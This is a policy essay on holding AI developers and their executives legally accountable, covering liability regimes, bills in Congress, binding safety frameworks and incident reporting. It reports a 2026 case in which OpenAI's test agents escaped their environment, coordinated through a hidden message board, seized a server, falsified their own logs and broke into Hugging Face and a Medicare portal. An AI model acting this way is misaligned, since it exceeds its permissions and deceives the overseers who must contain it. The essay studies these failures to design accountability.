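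Control and knowledge matter most when a forum assigns blame, but ability to pay matters at least as much when it arranges compensation. Several parties can therefore have to answer for different things after the same incident.

| Candidate | Control over the risk | Likely knowledge | Ability to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | High, over training, testing and release | Holds the records, though no single person may understand them all | Highest, but too little for a very large catastrophe |
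| Board | Can set limits and replace the chief executive, but rarely sees single decisions | Mostly what management reports | Limited, and usually insured |
| Chief executive | High, especially over pace and budgets | Good on strategy, uneven on technical warnings | Sometimes large, but small beside a catastrophe |
| Engineer | Over code and settings, seldom over release dates | Best on technical detail | Low |
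| Outside evaluator | None, unless a contract or law grants some | Depends on access | Usually low |
| Business customer | Over the agent's task, credentials and permissions | Knows its own systems, not how the developer trained the model | Varies widely |

The company should usually pay the victims, who should not have to work out which employee made the mistake. But a company can pay without the people who took the risk losing anything, so the body judging the company may also need to hold someone inside it responsible.

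Directors of OpenAI and Anthropic can already be held personally liable in some cases, because both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors who make no good-faith effort to monitor a central risk. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a listeria outbreak that killed three people, Delaware's Supreme Court let such a claim proceed because the ice cream maker's board allegedly had no system for overseeing food safety. The possibility of such a suit gives directors a reason to demand regular safety reports. However, directors owe their duty to monitor risks to the company and its shareholders, who have little reason to sue over a risk that falls on outsiders. Insurance also weakens the threat of personal liability. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing's directors settled a similar claim for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

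The chief executive is the best person to hold accountable when the complaint is about pace, such as a release date that left no time for testing. Florida has sued OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as well as the company. Whoever brings such a case should have to show what the chief executive decided or ignored, because being in charge is weak evidence of fault.

Engineers are easy to blame, for the reason Elish gives. An engineer who falsifies a test result should answer for it. An engineer who ran an approved test with a flaw nobody caught should have to explain what happened, but punishing them would do little except discourage them from explaining. An outside evaluator should answer for the honesty and competence of its work, but not for a release it had no power to stop.

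### Contracts that blame the customer

Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability still applies. According to Dickinson Wright, a large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. This is partly defensible when the customer was careless. The customer chooses the agent's task and gives it passwords, and many businesses seem to do so casually. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had found agents running that nobody had approved, though they warn that the figure is rough and that a vendor of control tools commissioned the survey.

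Customers cannot retrain the model or inspect how the provider trained it. A contract clause that makes them pay for every mistake therefore charges them for failures that only the provider could have prevented, and gives the provider less reason to prevent them. It would be fairer for customers to answer for the permissions they grant, and for the provider to answer for agents that act outside those permissions.

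Such a clause binds only the parties that agreed to it. If a bank's agent destroys a hospital's records, the hospital can still sue the developer, which might then use the contract to recover the money from the bank. In July, OpenAI was running its own agents, so there was no customer. Some senators want to limit these terms. The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill on developer and deployer liability, has a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

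### What personal liability has changed elsewhere

US food and drug law goes furthest in holding executives personally responsible. Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a misdemeanour without knowing about the violation. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. He had delegated the problem to others, but he had the authority to prevent or correct it and did not. An executive who was powerless to prevent the violation has a defence.

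Park was fined $250. Two egg executives were each sentenced to three months in jail after a 2010 salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors did not show that they knew their eggs were contaminated. Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, and good evidence that it made food safer is hard to find. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) says that being personally responsible for his supplement company's products kept him awake at night and made him look for risks that were not on any checklist. He now invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is arguing for a burden on companies in which he has a stake, but one founder's memory of his own conduct is weak evidence.

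The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executives and finance chiefs of listed companies to certify the financial reports. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove what the executive knew. In an early case in 2005, a jury acquitted HealthSouth's chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who blamed his subordinates, even though all five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

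Studies of the Act's effects are mixed. In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem found that investors barely reacted to the first certifications. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), Cohen, Dey and Lys found that after the Act, companies manipulated their accounts less but manipulated their business operations more, for example by cutting useful spending to meet a target. The Act also changed auditing and board rules, so neither shift can be attributed to signatures alone. A safety certificate for AI models could similarly lead executives to move risky work into areas the certificate doesn't cover.

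The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016, assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Banks must give the regulator a statement of what each senior manager is responsible for, and the regulator approves the appointment. If the bank then breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager if it proves that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

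The case of the bank TSB is close to the problems of an AI developer. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many out of their accounts. In 2023 the Bank of England's regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had relied on assurances that a supplier was ready without checking them well enough. The regulator did not have to show that he intended any harm or caused the whole failure.

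In the same regulator's 2020 evaluation, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individuals' behaviour. But firms may well have answered favourably because their supervisor was asking, and the evaluation had no comparison group. The regime has led to few penalties. Recklessly causing a bank to fail is a separate criminal offence that carries up to seven years in prison, but no one has been convicted of it.

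The British model seems the best starting point for frontier developers, mainly because managers know their duty in advance and the regulator can act on a failure of care before a catastrophe, though the evidence that the model prevents harm is modest. The American food rule would make it easier to hold a negligent executive liable, but it is tolerable partly because its penalties are light.

### What two bills in Congress would punish

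US prosecutors would find it hard to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to the July break-in, because they must show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not bring such a charge under the current statute. The law professor Paul Ohm told senators that the reports on the break-in would read like an indictment with a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee".

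Ohm's substitution is effective but hides the legal problem. A court can attribute an employee's intent to the employer, whereas Dickinson Wright points out that a leading statement of US agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. That makes it hard for a company to deny responsibility for the damage, but leaves prosecutors without a guilty mind to attribute to anyone.

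Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy want to close this gap with the AI Agent Accountability Act. It goes further than the outline that Hawley gave in September, reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, because it also covers companies that should have known what their agents could do. As MeriTalk summarises it, there are different rules for the two kinds of company:

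- An operator would be liable if it knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss.
- A developer would be liable, in criminal and civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

The rule for operators is odd because software has no state of mind in law. If the final text keeps this wording, courts will have to decide whose recklessness counts. The rule for developers is clearer but broad. "Had reason to know" is a test for carelessness, and after 2026 any frontier developer probably has reason to know. Most cases would then depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill would also let the federal and state attorneys general sue to block hacking offences by operators and developers.

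Murphy says the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly "or face prison time". A company cannot be imprisoned, so prosecutors would have to show that a particular executive was responsible for the missing safeguards, which brings back the problem of many hands.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would punish a company for building a forbidden system even if the system harmed nobody. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out actions to disempower humanity, and it would pause advanced development until a new federal department writes safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists penalties of up to 20 years in prison for people and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors compare the prison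 term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the 20-year maximum applies to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside a company if they break the law recklessly. That wording seems to spare ordinary employees.

This approach avoids moral luck, since the penalty does not depend on a disaster happening. It has more difficulty meeting the requirement of a known rule. The sponsors' definition covers systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains", or that someone could easily modify to do so, but developers cannot always tell what a model can do until they have trained it. Before anyone risked 20 years in prison, the new department would need to turn the definition into tests that developers could run during training.

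Neither bill is law. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that Hawley and Murphy had introduced their bill, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. Tom's Guide reports that the superintelligence bill, introduced in September, remains in committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass, even with support from some employees of AI companies. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors could reintroduce them.

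### Whether executives should face prison

Supporters of prison terms first argue that fines are too weak. Tsetis complains that AI leaders can make billions from decisions that endanger everyone else while risking nothing personally, and that a corporate fine is "just another line item". A company can often cover an executive's legal costs and insurers may pay a settlement, but the executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. Prison also deters founders who care more about being first than about any fine, because imprisonment would take them out of the race.

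*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), a systematic review of research on other industries, found little consistent evidence that punitive sanctions alone deter corporate offending. Results were better where authorities combined several measures, such as inspections and penalties. This casts doubt on Leopold's suspicion that one serious prosecution would change the AI industry almost overnight, but does not rule it out, because few executives in the underlying studies faced a realistic prospect of prison.

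Opponents' first objection is about intent. The RedState commentary *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) compares developer liability to making carmakers pay when robbers use their cars to get away. The objection is reasonable when outsiders misuse a model, but it does not fit the July break-in, in which OpenAI's own agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face without an outsider's involvement. Still, nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack, and a long prison term is hard to justify for someone who was merely careless.

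Prison terms could also produce scapegoats. A company under investigation has an incentive to blame one person, preferably someone junior or someone who has left. It might even create a job mainly so that whoever holds it can take the blame.

For catastrophic risk, the most serious drawback of prosecuting engineers may be that it encourages them to stay silent. An engineer who could face charges has a reason not to write down her doubts, and a lawyer will tell her not to discuss them. In the United States, a person can refuse to give self-incriminating testimony, but a company has no such right. The threat of prosecution could therefore deprive an inquiry of its best witnesses, unless prosecutors grant them immunity and give up using their testimony against them.

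The threat could drive away cautious people as well. Suppose a developer's head of safety thinks a model has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and she would go to prison if it did. She has a strong reason to resign, and the person most willing to replace her may be someone who puts the chance at 0.1 per cent. The decision would then be left to the person least worried about a disaster. Whether this would happen at AI companies is unknown.

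Tsetis's own proposal meets many of these objections. He would punish only leaders who knowingly release seriously risky systems, underfund safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. Prison is easiest to defend for concealment and for consciously ignoring a grave danger, because a careful person can avoid both. For carelessness, a fine or a ban from senior posts would be enough. The "reason to know" standard in Hawley and Murphy's bill is therefore suitable for compensation and court orders, but too low for prison.

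### A named owner for each decision

All these penalties require a forum to find out who decided what, and Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that developers write this down beforehand. For each consequential decision, the record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would later add what happened. Each decision's owner must be an identifiable person with real authority. The record must also cover the decisions that lead up to a release, including which incidents staff classed as minor.

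A developer that says publicly who can say no would need to give a name, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has tested that power, the developer should admit it. The most informative number is arguably how many decisions changed after a challenge. Many stops could be a sign of either vigilance or poor control earlier on.

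Each running agent would also need an owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date. A separate system would keep the log, because the agents in July falsified their own logs.

After a serious failure, a public review would judge the decision by what its owner knew at the time. Owners could defend a choice that turned out badly if they had weighed the evidence and answered objections in writing, but not if they had overridden a warning without giving a reason. An independent supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so junior staff could object safely. The proposal gives some protection against scapegoating, though Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that too much personal exposure leads people to choose whatever is easiest to defend. They compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. Nobody has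 tested the full proposal at a frontier developer, and three of the people who proposed it work on tools for this kind of decision review.

OpenAI's decision to restart its evaluations after rebuilding the service that the agents had used to communicate is a good test case. The table compares what a record should have contained before the restart with what Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of the incident provides.

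| Part of the record | Needed before the restart | Provided by the account |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A person with authority to keep the evaluations off | Unknown |
| Date | When that person approved the restart | Unknown |
| Evidence | What staff knew about the agents' messages | Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May, but whether they had connected it with the messages is unknown |
| Challenge | Any objection, with a written answer | Unknown |
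| Number | How many earlier runs staff had checked for similar behaviour | Unknown |
| Stop | Who could halt the agents, and when someone last tested it | Unknown |

The evidence row matters most for blame. If the person who approved the restart knew that agents had been passing messages between runs meant to stay separate, restarting without a fix was reckless, and that person should answer for it. If nobody had understood the messages, the restart was probably an honest mistake, and a forum should ask who judged the May traffic too minor to investigate. That may have been an engineer with more alerts than they had time to follow up, in which case the forum should call whoever decided how many people would read the alerts.

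## Setting the standard a developer is judged against

A forum needs a standard before it can call the restart of OpenAI's evaluations careless. It could ask whether OpenAI kept its public promises, followed its own safety framework, took reasonable care, or obeyed a government rule. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger level. These frameworks began as voluntary, but some laws now require companies to follow them.

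| Source of the standard | Who writes it | How fast it can change | How a forum proves a breach | How a developer can comply without becoming safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's promises | The company, sometimes after talks with a government | Overnight | Compares the promise with what the company did, if outsiders can find out | Promise only what it already does |
| A framework that law makes binding | The company, on topics that the law lists | As fast as the company likes, if it publishes its reasons | Compares the company's conduct with its own text | Write a framework that is easy to follow |
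| Reasonable care | Judges and juries, case by case | Slowly, through rulings | Hears experts on what a careful developer would have done | Collect paperwork that will look good in court |
| Government rules | A legislature or an agency | Often years for a statute, perhaps months for an agency | Tests or inspects against the rule | Design the model for the test |

A developer can hardly claim not to know a standard it wrote itself, so promises and frameworks easily meet the requirement that a rule be known. Their weakness is that the developer also decides how strict they are. A duty of reasonable care can require more than the whole industry does, but a developer may not learn exactly what it required until a court rules on an accident.

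### Whether companies keep their word

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to run it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what the indicator described. Two people independently scored each company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

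The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic at 80. Apple, which had signed up a year after the first companies, scored 13. The average for protecting model weights was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero. The results section gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the company scores it reports fit the lower figure. Only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering their trust and safety teams.

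These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The scoring was also generous in places. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. The study also doesn't show whether any company changed its behaviour because of its promise. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months later on what they did about each commitment, including whether they changed anything.

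About 18 months after the study's cut-off date, the top-scoring company's agents broke into Hugging Face. None of the study's indicators measured whether a company could contain a model it was testing, so the break-in does not contradict the study. But it shows that a company can keep most of its promises and still fail at something they don't cover.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, another group of 16 companies, overlapping with the first, promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that copied every good practice found in any of the frameworks would have scored only 52 per cent. Most frameworks did not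 specify how capable a model would have to be before the company paused development. The study graded the quality of the written commitments, so a company could follow its framework perfectly and still score badly.

Vague terms make it hard to tell when a company has broken a commitment. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without details of its safety testing. Google had called the first version experimental and published safety information some weeks later. Whether it broke its commitments depends on whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release.

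A broken promise can still have legal consequences. California alleges that OpenAI's promises about safety and security were deceptive, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). CBS News reports that, according to the state, the company had assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight during testing. For this part of its case, the state can compare what OpenAI said with what it did, which is easier than establishing how a well-run laboratory would have behaved. But other developers may decide to promise less.

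### How a framework becomes a duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them less room to do so. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose almost the same duty from 1 January 2027. The European Union instead has a voluntary code of practice that helps companies show that they comply with its AI Act.

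| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The framework duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue | The same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | For its safety chapter, signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
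| What developers must publish | The framework, a report with each new model, and reasons for any material change to the framework within 30 days | The same | Summaries where these help to manage the risk. Full documents go to the EU's AI Office |
| What counts as a breach | Failing to publish, making misleading statements, failing to report a critical incident, or not following one's own framework | The same, and operating without a current disclosure statement | The code is not law, so the breach is of the AI Act |

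Both state laws list ten topics that a framework must cover. The last is how the developer manages catastrophic risk from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The July break-in fits this topic well, so a forum could ask what OpenAI's framework required for agents under test and whether its staff had complied.

Neither law tells the developer what to write under each heading, so developers have an incentive to keep their commitments vague. Suppose two developers each check their agents' logs once a month. One promised weekly checks in its framework, and the other promised checks "as appropriate". Only the first has broken the law, although they were equally careless.

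The frameworks that the two states require differ slightly in wording, though Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one, which gives the state a better argument against a vague document. New York is also setting up an office in its financial regulator that can write rules under the act and demand further reports and publications. It is less clear that this office could order a developer to adopt a stricter safeguard.

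The EU code goes further on content. In the wording reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. A company could therefore follow its framework exactly and still fall short because the framework is years behind good practice. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories may also go ahead with a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. Independent experts drafted the code, and the title page of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, now co-chair of the UN panel, as a working group chair.

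Developers must comply with the EU's AI Act whether or not they sign its voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft as signatories, but not Meta, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't sign can show compliance by other means, and the Commission can demand information, obtain access to models or order recalls from August 2026. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the safety chapter could shape expectations of frontier developers worldwide.

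California's SB 53 makes developers disclose to the public, whereas the EU's AI Act makes them disclose to regulators, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A regulator can see secrets that would be dangerous to publish. Public documents let journalists and rival researchers look for breaches, which is useful when a state has few specialists of its own.

In an early dispute under SB 53, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune reported. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" risk in cybersecurity, and the group read the company's framework as requiring safeguards at that level against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous, that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods,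 and that it was confident it had complied.

Only the state's attorney general can take such a dispute to court, so a court may never rule on an allegation from anyone else. OpenAI also created the ambiguity itself. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and applying the same rule to safety frameworks would give developers a reason to write them clearly.

### Anthropic rewrites its own standard

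Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was probably the best-known voluntary framework. It included a pledge to pause if the company did not have adequate safeguards for a model's dangers. A rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The new policy relies on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the company's planned safety work, and on Risk Reports about its models.

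The company's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that Anthropic would help no one by stopping model training while competitors continued. Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger level, and that a company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards without outside help.

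Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that the change was further evidence that society is unprepared for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. The exception for close competition is also hard to defend because a pledge matters most when rivals are close behind. A company with a comfortable lead can pause without falling behind, so it needs little persuading.

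Kaplan's argument depends on the claims that rivals would not slow down and that Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes the outcome safer. Both may be true, but outsiders can't easily check them, and both favour what the company would want to do anyway. Still, a pledge protects nobody if the company would break it under pressure, and it is better for Anthropic to admit that in advance. If it is futile for one developer to pause alone, that also supports a rule requiring every developer to pause under the same conditions.

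SB 53 would not have stopped the rewrite. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification, but it does not need anyone to approve the justification. Anthropic had also issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its scaling policy as a voluntary document, so the pledge may never have been legally binding. A stricter statute could require developers to give notice before weakening a framework, and to keep following the old version for any model already in training.

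### Reasonable care

In negligence cases, courts compare a developer's conduct with what a reasonably careful developer would have done, regardless of what the developer had promised. OpenAI's defence that every major laboratory has identified the same problem is weak against this standard. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugs at the time had none either, but the court still found a breach of duty because a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one.

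Learned Hand, the judge in that case, later expressed the idea as a formula: reasonable care includes a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is how much the precaution reduces the chance of that loss. Suppose that better isolation for AI agents costs $30 million and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected saving is $100 million, so a careful company would pay for it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected saving falls to $10 million and the company could reasonably refuse. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten, so a court could find a credible expert to support either answer.

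Lesser harms are easier to judge because people have more experience with them. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports California's claim that the July attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. Engineers can give useful evidence on whether that environment met ordinary computer security standards.

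Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force through negligence law, since a court can use them as evidence of reasonable practice. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency, NIST. This helps victims, who can cite a published standard instead of having to establish for themselves what reasonable practice is. It may also discourage a developer from adopting a stricter standard than its rivals, because a plaintiff could use every lapse as evidence of negligence.

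California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to avoid critical harms. In its findings for SB 53, the legislature still says that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but the act does not make due care a duty. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do with their models. But SB 53 leaves duties under other laws in place, so a developer can follow its framework and still lose a negligence suit.

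### Letting government write the rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes report that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. The auditor could provide the checks that the 2023 commitments lacked if it can report to someone other than the company paying it.

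Thirteen days earlier, by contrast, 20 organisations had asked the Senate to have the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory and enforceable safety standards. In their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories acknowledge that companies have made progress on voluntary transparency, but say that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". They also want independent evaluations before companies deploy models, including internally, and want states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, signed as an individual.

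The letter is right that governments should have the final say on the standards. The companies that signed the accord are rivals, and Anthropic's rewrite shows how competition can weaken a commitment that only one of them has made. A government can bind them all at once, and it answers to the people who would suffer if the standard were too low. The letter leaves open the harder question of what the standards should require.

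Government rules can be strict and still miss the danger. According to lawyers at Crowell & Moring, the planned AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down. An inspector could easily check for that ability, but it is of little use unless the company notices that a shutdown is needed, and OpenAI took about two months to recognise what its agents were doing. Similarly, a fixed limit on training compute could lead a company to stop just below it and improve the model in other ways.

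Formal rules can also create false confidence. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. They are more positive about aviation, where software developers must document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it. But regulators still certified the Boeing 737 MAX before its two fatal crashes.

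Several proposals in Congress are meant to combine public standards with the companies' knowledge. The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, would require safety assessments and independent audits. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act would have NIST lead a process for testing and verifying models. This division of labour makes sense if the government decides the few things a company should not decide for itself, such as the level of danger at which it must stop, and leaves testing methods to frameworks that can change quickly. A duty of reasonable care would then cover dangers that neither the government nor the companies had foreseen.

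There is little direct evidence on which rules would reduce catastrophic risk, so legislators often turn to expert opinion. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts about 27 measures. The experts said whether each would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, and discrimination. Support varied with the kind of risk:

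- Reporting incidents and sharing security information: 70 to 91 per cent agreed.
- Risk assessments before release: 70 to 86 per cent.
- Outside audits before release: 62 to 87 per cent.
- Danger thresholds that a third party sets and that trigger an immediate halt: 51 to 78 per cent.

At least 91 per cent thought each measure was technically feasible. A majority supported the thresholds for every kind of risk, even though thresholds would take the most important decision away from the developer.

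The survey's questions assumed that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that competent regulators oversaw it, so the answers are not evidence of whether a voluntary version would work. Only about 8 per cent of respondents worked in industry, where people would know most about the practical obstacles. The four risks did not include loss of control as a separate category, and the survey is from 2024, before agents had done anything like the July break-in.

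Such opinion data can show which measures informed people think are worth trying and where they disagree. The percentages are the share of experts who expected a measure to help, so they do not show how much it would help. They also do not help a legislator decide where to set a halt threshold.

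## Learning what happened: incident reports and whistleblowers

Incident reporting had some of the strongest support in that survey of experts. A court cannot apply any standard to an event it never hears about. In 2026, outsiders sometimes learned what OpenAI's agents had done only months later, and sometimes from a source other than OpenAI.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The break-in at Hugging Face became public within days, but an intrusion into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, took much longer to emerge. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into the portal and retrieved non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report and from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which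 draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| Who found it | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a review of old records |
| OpenAI connected it with its agents | 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| The public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July, from OpenAI | Late September, from Australia's prime minister |
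| Delay from intrusion to public knowledge of OpenAI's role | 10 days | More than three months |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and published a notice without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection four days later, when the two companies compared the stolen credentials each had found.

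The OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised traffic around 26 May had also seen an agent using an improvised message board. On 27 June an alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using the same kind of message board and probing the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and restarted the evaluations on 7 July. According to its technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

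Some staff had therefore connected the traffic with the messages ten days before the restart, but the people who most needed to know had not heard about it. This complicates any rule that starts a deadline when "the company" discovers an incident. If only senior managers' knowledge counts, a company can postpone the deadline by not telling them.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew enough to give a warning but waited about four weeks before emailing an address that Services Australia, a government agency, keeps for security tips from the public. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it is better to inform people "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*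 (2026). He also agreed that without the email the breach might have gone undiscovered, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that it told the New South Wales government about a more recent incident within 48 hours.

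The Australian side was slow too. Services Australia took almost 36 hours to notice the email and five days to confirm the flaw, which it rated low-impact. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Meanwhile, the agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Such a request is reasonable while a security flaw is unfixed, but it shows that a victim may prefer silence. A duty to tell the victim therefore cannot replace a duty to tell a regulator.

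Outside researchers revealed a third case. In September, a team led by the Nightingale Collective published evidence that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The next day OpenAI acknowledged the episode and said it had not disclosed it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that the company's leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

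### What the investigators could see

OpenAI's technical report describes in detail how the agents got out and what they reached. The security company CrowdStrike helped validate key findings. But the report concentrates on technical lessons, and OpenAI was still separately reviewing how its staff respond when a model misbehaves in training or testing. The report therefore records that the on-call staff let the June run continue, but includes little about what they knew or why they thought this was safe.

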